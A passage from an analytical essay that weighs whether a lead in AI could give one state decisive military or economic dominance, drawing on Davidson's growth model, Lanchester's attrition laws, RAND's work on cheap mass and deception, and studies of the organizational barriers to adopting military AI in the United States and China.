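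Pimpale expects the first dangerous inventions to be ones people already foresee, and gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. But the United States did not have a bomb until 1945, after physicists had made further discoveries and an enormous industrial project had produced the fuel. A superintelligence might make the discoveries much sooner and replace some tests with simulations, but it would still need the fuel.

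Robot factories would let the leader build large numbers of weapons as well as better ones. Aschenbrenner writes of millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The factories would need minerals, electricity, chips and a first generation of robots built by people. He regards robotics as mainly a software problem and expects it to delay the factories by a few years at most. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues, however, that if military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of drones and other important weapons, slow progress in robotics could keep AI from producing them fast enough, at least in the short term.

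The value of a lead in production depends on how quickly the factories multiply. Aschenbrenner expects the economy to grow by 30% a year or more, and possibly to double several times a year. At 30%, a country that starts six months before an otherwise identical rival produces only 14% more than the rival. If output doubles every three months, the same head start lets it produce four times as much.

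Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers an even more extreme case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A company that started with $1 trillion of factories and machines and doubled that amount every month could overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, in nine months. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI arrives, so the same growth would take nine years. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because by then the company would have AI well beyond AGI.

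Only the cyberattack could plausibly work within months using equipment that already exists. The other routes need a longer lead, and rivals would have a good chance of noticing the construction of sensor networks or robot factories and trying to stop it.

### Outgrowing the world without fighting

Davidson mainly asks whether a country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, and he calls his answer speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. While they all grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would remain so.

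AGI and capable robots could change this by letting a country use its output to make more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so the growth rate would rise. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then *k* times the country's output, so a bigger economy grows faster.

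In an invented example, the leading country starts with 60% of world output, and the other countries form a single bloc with which it does not trade. The leader's economy grows at 6% a year at first and the bloc's at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
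| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The gap changes little for ten years and then widens very quickly. Soon afterwards, the leader's output becomes infinite in the equation. This is impossible in reality, so the result depends on how much growth can accelerate before it reaches physical limits. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

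The first difficulty is that other countries can trade. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the countries that produce the other 75% traded freely with one another, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, and Davidson thinks that AI could get the United States there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%.

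No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, for example, it would have to reinvent the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson answers that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have the larger share, and that a fast-growing economy would soon recover. The leader might even get a favourable trade deal just by threatening a break.

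Davidson finds the objection about copying more convincing. Countries that are behind can imitate others' inventions, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make more money by showing a German factory how to build advanced robots than by refusing to. To stop this, the government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson thinks blocking them would take a large, coordinated effort, most likely by a bloc of American allies against authoritarian states or by a small group that had seized power in a coup.

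How well a rival can copy the leader's technology depends on the AI it can use. If German engineers had to take apart an American robot without help from advanced AI, the design could be obsolete before they understood it. They might catch up quickly if they could rent AI almost as good as the AI that designed the robot. The economic argument therefore depends on how much better the leader's AI is than the best AI its rivals can use.

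Davidson also considers whether a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while ahead could keep its position after others copied its technology. Permanence matters because some definitions of a decisive strategic advantage, such as the one in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), require it to last indefinitely. Davidson leaves open whether the leader could take more than its share of world output.

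He deliberately leaves out military interference, which is a large omission. Other states would see their share of world output shrinking and could impose an embargo or attack before the leader turned its wealth into weapons. Wealth alone also would not let the leader dictate to a nuclear-armed state, even one as poor as North Korea.

### What extraordinary weapons might not achieve

Weisiger's essay replies to the military version of the argument. He does not predict whether AGI is coming, and he accepts that it would give its owner real advantages. But he thinks people overestimate what those advantages could achieve, even if AGI made better and faster decisions than any general.

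A capable enemy avoids being predictable, which limits how much better decisions can help. Even a perfect player sometimes loses to an opponent who varies its strategy unpredictably. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded because the French and British commanders misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had realized their mistake sooner, they might have cut off the German army. An AGI could have identified the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed. An AGI could also find the way through a well-prepared defence that would involve the fewest losses, but those losses might still be heavy.

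Countermeasures and industrial capacity limit the gains from faster action. Weisiger notes that in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. A system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relies on AI has to keep replacing its machines, and how hard it can fight depends on how many its factories can produce. He also expects AI to strengthen well-supplied defences, which would help a state that only wants to hold its ground.

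These points are persuasive for a war in which one side adds AGI to weapons like today's, but weaker against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the leader has already done decades' worth of weapons research. Counter-inventions work when both sides invent at similar speeds. If the slower side needs ten years to counter a weapon that its opponent developed in one, it may lose the war first. And if robot factories could really turn out billions of drones, replacing losses would not be much of a constraint. Weisiger and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree more about how quickly superintelligence could turn ideas into equipment than about war itself.

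Weisiger's political objection does not depend on that question. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq, and he argues that this was not for lack of military power. He also does not believe AI could write propaganda good enough to make people act against their core interests. People who suspected a foreign AI had written a message might resist even harder.

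Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants use stone-age technology and have violently driven off visitors. Even with far better technology, modern states have not been able to impose their will on the islanders without causing morally unacceptable harm. Mateusz accepts that the comparison is limited because outsiders have little to gain from the island. A government that wanted to dominate the world would try harder and might tolerate much greater harm.

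The strength of the political objection also depends on the leading state's aim. Rebuilding a country's government requires cooperation from many of its people, but forcing a rival to shut down its AI projects may only require its leaders to give in. Aschenbrenner's aim is something like the second. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous technology.

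He also describes how a dictator could do without cooperation by using millions of obedient robots to police the population and AI to search for dissent. An occupier with such a force would not have to worry about soldiers' deaths, which helped turn voters against earlier occupations. But it would need a vast number of robots, and it would have to be willing to rule this way. Pimpale counts this willingness as part of the advantage, so a weapon or method of control that could give a dictatorship a decisive advantage might not give one to a democracy.

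## The argument that cheap weapons and concealment cancel the advantage

A slower state may not need weapons or decisions as good as its opponent's. If it has enough cheap weapons and hides them well, the faster side may run out of missiles, or waste them on decoys, before it wins.

The most developed version of this case is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The report divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won*, it examines how each would change if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. It concludes that large numbers of cheap weapons gain value, hiders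 can keep much better-equipped finders uncertain, armies still need to leave some decisions to local units, and cyber defence may improve more than cyber offence.

Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary. They wrote it to advise the US military, which they think should look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, local initiative and cyber resilience. A weaker state and its opponent could both follow this advice.

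### Why numbers count twice

The case for quantity rests on a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose that a force of jets meets a force of drones, and that every aircraft can fire on every enemy aircraft. There are A jets and B drones. Each jet shoots down *a* drones a minute, and each drone shoots down *b* jets a minute. The losses per minute are then:

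dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −bB

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dA/dB = bB/(aA), which rearranges to aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives:

aA² − bB² = constant

If aA² is larger than bB² at the start, it stays larger, so some jets are left when all the drones have been destroyed. A force's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units times the square of their number, which is known as Lanchester's square law. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

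Under Lanchester's square law, if a jet is ten times as effective as a drone, A jets and B drones are equally strong when B² = 10A². The drones therefore need to outnumber the jets by √10, or about 3.2 to one. An army that decides faster can destroy more targets a minute, and doubling that rate doubles its strength, whereas doubling its number of units quadruples it.

The RAND team applied the law to the Me 262, the German jet fighter of 1945. By ScienceBlog's account, it was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft, yet three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to overcome it. The team suggests that nine to one is probably about the best ratio any side can achieve against a sophisticated peer. That limit does not apply to a small state with old equipment, and it would not hold in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where the leader's weapons are decades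 ahead. The slower side would need ten times as many weapons to match ones that are 100 times as effective, and a hundred times as many to match ones that are 10,000 times as effective.

ScienceBlog gives a modern example in which 950 cheap drones beat 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. When the last jet falls, about 304 drones are left, so the drones have lost about 646, or only about two for each jet. The jets would destroy nine drones for each jet lost only while the two sides were equal in number. ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins "every time", which is true of the equations because they leave out luck. But the drones needed 900 aircraft just to match the jets, and a few minutes of bad luck could erase their margin of 50.

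### What the extra numbers cost

For most of the history of air combat, a side that relied on numbers had to spend more in total than a side that relied on quality. The RAND team thinks AI could reverse this. An uncrewed aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot with years of training, and an air force can store it like a missile and test it occasionally. The team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

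The table uses that price ratio to compare the two forces. It also includes a second rule, the linear law, under which a force's strength is proportional to its numbers.

| How many times as effective the expensive aircraft is | Cheap aircraft needed per expensive one, square law | Cost compared with the expensive force | Cheap aircraft needed per expensive one, linear law | Cost compared with the expensive force |
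|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 43% | 4 | 85% |
| 9 | 3.0 | 64% | 9 | 191% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 67% | 10 | 213% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 106% | 25 | 532% |

The cheap force saves money until the expensive aircraft is about 22 times as effective (4.7 squared) under the square law, but only until it is 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. The argument for cheap mass can therefore depend on which law describes the fight.

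The price ratio is also uncertain. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, an analysis of fighter aircraft costs, gives a much larger ratio, with the original estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter about ten times the price of an uncrewed aircraft. Its figures leave out development and upkeep, which can exceed the purchase price. Including upkeep might widen the gap further if drones really can be stored for years.

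### When numbers count only once

The square law applies only if every unit can fire on every enemy unit. In a mountain pass wide enough for one vehicle, the rest of the column waits behind and cannot shoot. The battle becomes a series of duels, and if each good vehicle destroys ten poor ones before it is lost, the side with the poor vehicles needs ten times as many.

Numbers also count only once when both sides fire into an area without seeing their targets. Crowded targets are then easier to hit by chance, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

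dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing these gives dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB stays constant, and a side's strength is its quality times its number. This is one form of the linear law. It also creates a tension in the case for the slower state, because the drones get the full benefit of their numbers only if they can find the expensive aircraft, and a great power that hides its best weapons removes that benefit.

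Longer range has a similar effect. If the 300 jets in ScienceBlog's example each shoot down two drones before the drones can fire back, only 350 drones are left. The jets then win, losing about 24 aircraft.

Speed can help the jets too. If they catch the drones in two separate groups of 475, they defeat both and still have about 200 aircraft. This is the arithmetic behind Allen and Husain's claim that a small force can destroy a larger one piece by piece if machines gather and scatter the smaller force fast enough. To prevent this, the drones have to arrive together, which usually requires radio contact despite enemy jamming. Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, examined a possible solution, a closed network in which cheap drones depend on nothing outside the group. This removes the long link to headquarters, but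 a jammer close to the swarm could still interfere with the drones' links to one another.

However, Lanchester's equations ignore ammunition limits, which favour the drones. If a jet carries six missiles and half of them hit, it can shoot down only three drones before it has to land, no matter how good its software is. The 300 jets would run out of missiles after destroying 900 drones, leaving 50 still flying.

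### How a slower state can attack the sources of speed

A fast kill chain needs sensors to detect targets, links to carry the data and models to interpret it. The slower state can interfere with all three.

Dispersal gives the attacker more places to search and strike. One large missile may destroy ten guns parked side by side, but not ten guns a kilometre apart. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, observed that armies have had to spread out as weapons became more lethal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine*. Spreading out used to mean giving up massed fire, but long-range weapons let scattered units fire at the same target, so a modern army loses less of it by dispersing.

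Jamming fills a radio channel with noise, so a drone's video does not reach the analyst or an order does not reach the drone. The attacker can respond with software that lets the drone finish the attack on its own, but that software must then identify the target without human help, which makes decoys more useful.

Decoys and false data are effective against AI models. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums this up as "find and fool". Machine learning is better and much faster than people at spotting objects in a cluttered scene, but is also easy to deceive.

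In a hypothetical example, an army hides 100 guns among 400 decoys. An attacker who cannot tell them apart hits a real gun with one missile in five. The attacker then gets software that recognizes 90% of the guns and mistakes 10% of the decoys for guns. The software picks out 90 guns and 40 decoys, so 69% of the missiles now hit a gun. To bring the share back down to one in five, the defender would need 3,600 decoys, nine times as many as before, or would have to improve its 400 decoys until the software mistakes 90% of them for guns.

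### AI for the side that hides

AI may be well suited to improving decoys. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) describes how a generative adversarial network could do it. In such a network, one program produces fakes and another tries to detect them, and each improves by learning from the other's results. The method became known for realistic pictures of people who do not exist, but an army could use it to imitate the radar echo or heat pattern of a missile battery.

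Geist and Blumenthal imagine a "fog of war machine", a program that plans deception for a whole army. It could coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and the positions of real equipment. ScienceBlog adds that it could schedule troop movements for times when no satellite was overhead and reveal a few real units on purpose to increase the confusion. The program could also try to make the enemy's sensor data meaningless rather than plant a particular false belief. Geist and Blumenthal give the example of a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognizable object. Sensor data like that would give analysts and software nothing to act on.

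Armies have usually planned deception unsystematically. Even the British planners who persuaded Germany to expect the Allied landing at Calais instead of Normandy in the Second World War worked informally. Commanders have also been reluctant to commit troops and equipment to a trick that might fail. Software that planned deception continuously could make it more reliable and reduce the troops and equipment it requires.

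Geist and Blumenthal think AI will help hiders more than finders because hiders have better data. An army can photograph and measure its own equipment as often as it likes, while its enemy has to learn from noisy glimpses, some of them false. A program that detects fakes also needs genuine examples for comparison. The hider can keep these scarce, or mix fake signals into its real radio traffic in peacetime so that the enemy trains its models on bad data.

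The finder also has to combine reports from many sensors and work out which ones refer to the same object. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Ten decoys that look real to all three sensors raise that to about 6 × 10³⁶. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team points out that this problem is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because an attacker needs only a list of targets that is right often enough. Delivery companies also face NP-hard problems when they plan their routes, and they use software that finds good answers without finding the best one.

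The team's other reason is stronger. As with quiet submarines, no program can analyse information it does not have. If a gun and a decoy produce the same readings in every sensor the attacker has, the attacker needs a different sensor to tell them apart. However, the RAND report is not independent confirmation of Geist and Blumenthal's conclusions, because Geist is one of its seven authors.

### Where concealment fails

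An attacker can counter better hiding with more sensors, which cheap drones have made much less expensive to deploy in large numbers. If a drone has a 10% chance of noticing a hidden gun on each pass, and the passes are independent, the gun has only a 12% chance of escaping 20 passes. But a net that hides a gun from one camera will probably hide it from 20 identical cameras, so the attacker does better with different kinds of sensor. A wooden decoy gun may fool a camera, but it is cold at night and sends no radio signals. The defender can add a heater and a transmitter, but this adds to the cost, and the outcome then depends on whether another kind of sensor costs less than a better decoy.

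Even if nobody can hide on the battlefield, the stronger side might not gain an advantage. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a paper from an American think tank, predicts that transparency will favour defence but also make a first strike more tempting. Attacking forces usually have to move and gather, which makes them easier to see than defenders who stay in prepared positions. Weaker states can also buy some of the same information as stronger ones. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws on the fighting in Ukraine, lists "democratized battlespace awareness" among the trends changing military deception.

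Hidden forces also usually have to reveal themselves to fight. An air-defence radar that stays switched off is hard to find, but it cannot guide a missile. A gun gives away its position when it fires. Concealment is therefore most useful to a state that can win by preserving its forces and using them occasionally, and less useful to one that has to stop an invasion within days.

Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that deception does not protect a defender from attacks that hit their target. They also do not claim that it always favours the defender, since an attacker can use it to hide where it will strike. They think AI might instead leave countries unable to tell whether attack or defence has the advantage, and make them feel less secure because they do not know what their enemies are hiding.

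### Command and cyber defence

The RAND team's finding on command also counts against the idea that one brilliant machine could direct a whole war. In armies that use "mission command", senior leaders set the goal and local units decide how to reach it. ScienceBlog reports that the team expects this arrangement to survive because AI makes thinking plentiful without giving everyone the same information. Soldiers at a forward post may know that a road has flooded before headquarters does, while headquarters may know that reinforcements are two days away. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes using AI to condense reports sent up the chain of command and turn them into short guidance for the units below, but it too treats this difference in knowledge as a permanent part of command.

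A slower state's scattered units can keep fighting after jamming cuts them off if they have clear goals. Not every government will allow local commanders that independence. A RAND study of Chinese military writings (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers recommend mission command, but that it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. A ruler who fears a coup may have similar reasons to restrict local commanders.

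Cyber defence is the least promising of the four contests for a slower state. An attacker now has to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that a defender must protect. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team thinks AI could reduce this imbalance by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone installs the software. But the AI would itself be a new weak point, because an enemy that took over an AI guarding a network could control the network.

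The opposite view also comes from RAND. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage. Both views could be right at different times. Better code protects new systems, but armies run many old ones, and attackers can use AI against those now. Attackers have recently begun exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, which fits Sulmeyer's argument better. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the academic debate, considers whether anyone can control access to advances in AI. Access could matter a great deal to a slower state, which would need models good enough to repair its software before a better-equipped attacker found the flaws.

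### Scharre's claim that the field is levelling

In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, Paul Scharre argues more broadly that the US military is losing the technological dominance it has long relied on. The United States used to have major leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons. Scharre thinks it will have no such advantage in drones and AI, and that more determined competitors will overtake it unless the Pentagon changes how it fights.

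Scharre begins with the 39-day American campaign against Iran in 2026. American aircraft dominated the sky, but when he wrote in June, Iran's government was still in power and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz. Because he attributes American dominance to traditional airpower, the campaign is better evidence that an edge in battle may not win a war than that AI is helping weaker states catch up.

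Scharre's claim about AI can hold despite the large American lead in computing power if most weapons need only modest AI. The software that guides a drone through its last kilometre has to run on a small chip inside the drone, because the drone cannot reach a data centre once its radio link fails. Large models matter more for intelligence analysis, planning and weapons research. His thesis is therefore more convincing for drones than for AI in general.

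### When the great power builds cheap weapons too

Great powers can use cheap weapons too. A photograph published by the Atlantic Council shows that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had low-cost LUCAS attack drones at one of its bases by November 2025. The Pentagon has since asked for tens of billions of dollars for drones, and Chinese officers are also writing about winning through quantity.

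If both sides buy the same drones, the square law heavily favours the richer side, which can buy more of them. Under that law, a force of 2,000 drones that meets 1,000 identical ones destroys them all and loses only 268. SCSP describes drones and the industry that makes them as the "true measure of one's strategic depth". By that measure, a small state would be worse off than when its opponent bought a few expensive jets.

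The great power may still be slow to make the change. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team warns that the Pentagon would have to accept losing drones and stop adding expensive features to each one. Cheap short-range drones also cannot cross an ocean, so the United States would have to bring them to bases or ships that its opponent could attack, while the opponent could launch from home. Distance does not protect a country that borders a great power in this way.

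### Which slower states could afford it

A large fleet of cheap robotic fighters would still be expensive. If an advanced jet costs $80 million, roughly the price of an American F-35, then 300 of them cost $24 billion. If a robotic fighter costs 4.7 times less, 950 of them cost about $16 billion, which is a third less than the jets but still more than most governments spend on their armed forces in a year. Only a great power or a rich middle power could buy such a fleet, and it would also need factories to replace losses or a supplier willing to keep selling during a war.

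Far more states can afford one-way attack drones. At an assumed $50,000 each, $100 million buys 2,000. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for such weapons, which are cheap but have the accuracy that once required an expensive cruise missile. A poor state can use them to damage bases, ships and refineries, but not to shoot down bombers. It can make a war more expensive for its opponent but cannot protect itself, so the result depends on how much each side is willing to suffer.

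Dispersal, tunnels and simple decoys cost even less, although a state has to prepare them before the war and train its troops to use them. Mountains, forests and large cities also offer more places to hide than open desert or a small island. More advanced deception is harder for a poor state. It can measure its own equipment, but to build convincing fakes it also has to know how they look to the enemy's sensors. A state without radar satellites could buy commercial radar images of its decoys and improve them until they matched the real equipment. It would still have to guess how the decoys looked to any sensor its opponent had kept secret.

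## The argument that organization and judgement limit what AI speed can do

An army with excellent AI may be slow even if its opponent has no decoys and few drones. Its soldiers may distrust the software, its data may be disorganized, and its commanders may be slow to approve the software's recommendations. Sceptics who study armies as organizations therefore doubt that the country with the best AI will have the fastest forces. They also doubt that the fastest forces will always win, because speed is of little use to a government that has chosen the wrong aim.

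### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made this case in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a shape under the trees is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, but people still have to supply the judgement.

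A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose software puts the chance that a truck is a launcher at *p*. The commander gives the destruction of a launcher a value of B and the destruction of a civilian truck a cost of C. Firing makes sense if pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(B + C)

If hitting a civilian truck is four times as bad as hitting a launcher is good, the commander should fire only when the software estimates a probability above 80% that the target is a launcher. If hitting the truck would make an ally leave the war, it might be 19 times as bad, and the threshold would rise to 95%. Better software makes the estimate more accurate, but the threshold depends on what the commander's government wants from the war.

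When the price of bread falls, people buy more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheap prediction to increase the demand for judgement in the same way, because each prediction leaves somebody with a choice to make. An army can avoid this if it can write a rule in advance, such as firing at any missile that is heading for the ship. Where cases differ too much for a rule, more people have to make decisions, including junior soldiers who know the local situation. How well AI performs a task then depends on the data and on how clear the aim is:

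| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aim | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

### Why war offers poor data and disputed aims

Lindsay's later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) explains why AI's success in business may not carry over to war. An online shop records millions of purchases and soon learns whether a recommendation worked. Wars are rare, and the people fighting them hide or falsify data. Companies and their customers also mostly obey the law, whereas an enemy can change tactics as soon as software learns to recognize the old ones.

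Ministers, generals and allies also often disagree about what a war is for, and an enemy can deepen the disagreement with disinformation or by making the other side choose between morally awkward targets. For these reasons, Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

Lindsay also revives a warning from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted an automated system to shoot down nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed. He wrote that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas's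 warning applies to the opening hours of a war between the United States and China. It applies less well to a long war, because armies that fly cheap drones every day can find and correct a fault within a day.

Prediction and judgement have also become harder to tell apart since 2020, as armies have begun to use language models in planning. Software with records of 10,000 decisions by experienced commanders could predict how they would judge a similar case. This might work for routine strikes, but few precedents exist for decisions such as whether to accept a ceasefire or attack a nuclear power's radar.

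### What Boyd meant by orientation

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that people who want to speed up the OODA loop usually misread John Boyd by treating its four steps as equally open to automation. In the fuller version of the loop that Boyd presented in 1995, orientation shapes all the other steps. Orientation includes a commander's culture, experience and understanding of the situation, which influence what the commander notices and which options come to mind.

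A faster loop does not correct a bad orientation. If a general mistakenly believes that an enemy's troop build-up is a bluff, he may read every new satellite picture as more evidence of a bluff. Receiving the pictures every minute instead of every day would only give him more chances to make the same mistake.

Goldfarb and Lindsay equate the orienting step of the OODA loop with prediction, which machines now do easily, while Johnson sees it as the most human step. Both descriptions are reasonable because orienting covers two activities. Software can often identify an object in a picture, but understanding why the enemy put it there takes knowledge of the enemy's politics and habits.

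Boyd also observed that higher levels of command take longer to complete a cycle, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm above them. Suppose a drone unit sees enemy trucks on a bridge and destroys the bridge within two minutes. If headquarters had planned to send tanks across it in the morning, the unit's speed has hurt its own side.

Johnson also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine more than they should. He cites research finding that people defer to machines more when they are stressed and short of time, conditions that a faster kill chain creates. An army could then act very fast while people approve strikes without really judging them. In that case, the lack of judgement would limit the quality of its decisions rather than their pace.

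Johnson goes further than Goldfarb and Lindsay, doubting that AI can reliably support commanders, let alone replace them. His argument is theoretical. He lists ways AI fails in unfamiliar situations, but he concedes that people also decide badly in them and does not compare how often each goes wrong. Some critics he mentions consider the OODA loop too vague to test. If they are right, that weakens both his argument and the argument for hyperwar.

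### Eight barriers in the American armed forces

Steckler (2026) provides more concrete evidence in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed defence officials, engineers and people with experience in Ukraine. Using autonomous drones as a case study, he finds eight kinds of barrier to adopting AI: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight.

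The best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Training data are also scarce, and no army has data about its next battlefield comparable to what the driverless-car company Waymo has about the places where its cars operate. Waymo has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in those places, and it still needs remote human operators for difficult situations.

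Steckler's evidence on culture comes partly from his own service. In Iraq in 2006, an American task force paired drones with Apache helicopters, and one commander says this raised the success rate of missions from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army drew the wrong lesson from this and, from 2014, attached ageing Shadow drones to Apache units to help their pilots. The Shadows took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, so some units left them behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the programme.

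Bureaucracy weakened the Replicator programme, which in 2023 promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Politics also keeps old equipment in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk drone, but congressional committees have repeatedly refused.

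American factories face high costs because the government restricts the use of Chinese parts in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". Higher wages also raise American costs. A Ukrainian drone company pays its workers an average of $500 a month, about a tenth of what comparable Americans earn.

Testing can take longer than development. The Navy signed the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. The helicopter first flew about a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. Ukraine was able to cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks because its drones are cheap enough to abandon when they fail.

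Even finished software may go unused. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of one of its warships delayed an AI update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. An order like the Pentagon's in January 2026 to install new models within 30 days cannot by itself create the training and trust that the captain lacked.

Oversight affects speed most directly. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If a launcher stays in place for 30 minutes on average, lengthening the wait from five minutes to an hour would by itself reduce the chance of catching it from 85% to 14%. The rules that governments set for their forces can therefore affect the outcome more than the software does.

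Steckler chose a hard case, because headquarters software needs no factory, battery or airframe and so should spread faster than autonomous drones. The LUCAS attack drone shows that the American system can sometimes move quickly. A company with perhaps 15 employees won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its drones were in combat less than a year later.

### Obstacles that Chinese writers report

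China's armed forces report many of the same problems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to military AI, including 20 by PLA-affiliated writers. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead, though many American officials worried that China was.

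They were particularly worried about data. Researchers at a Chinese naval academy wrote that the armed forces still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitized those records. The PLA's lack of recent combat makes the shortage worse. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than a real war, so a system trained on them may fail in battle. American forces have fought far more recently but also waste much of their data. Steckler cites a naval official who said in effect that the US Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce.

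The Chinese writers also complained about poor sensors, fragile communication links and weak testing. Without common technical standards, developers built systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", which made the systems hard to connect into the networks that the PLA's plans require. Several writers doubted that soldiers would trust software whose reasoning nobody could explain.

These articles may not describe the PLA accurately, because some of the authors had no access to secret programmes and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. They also predate the latest AI models. Bresnick cites more optimistic research on acquisitions, which found the PLA acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. The obstacles therefore did not prevent purchases, though a purchase does not prove that units use a system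 well. By Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning, logistics and maintenance should be the easier uses. Target recognition is riskier for an army with so little combat data.

### Whether scarcity makes armies adapt faster

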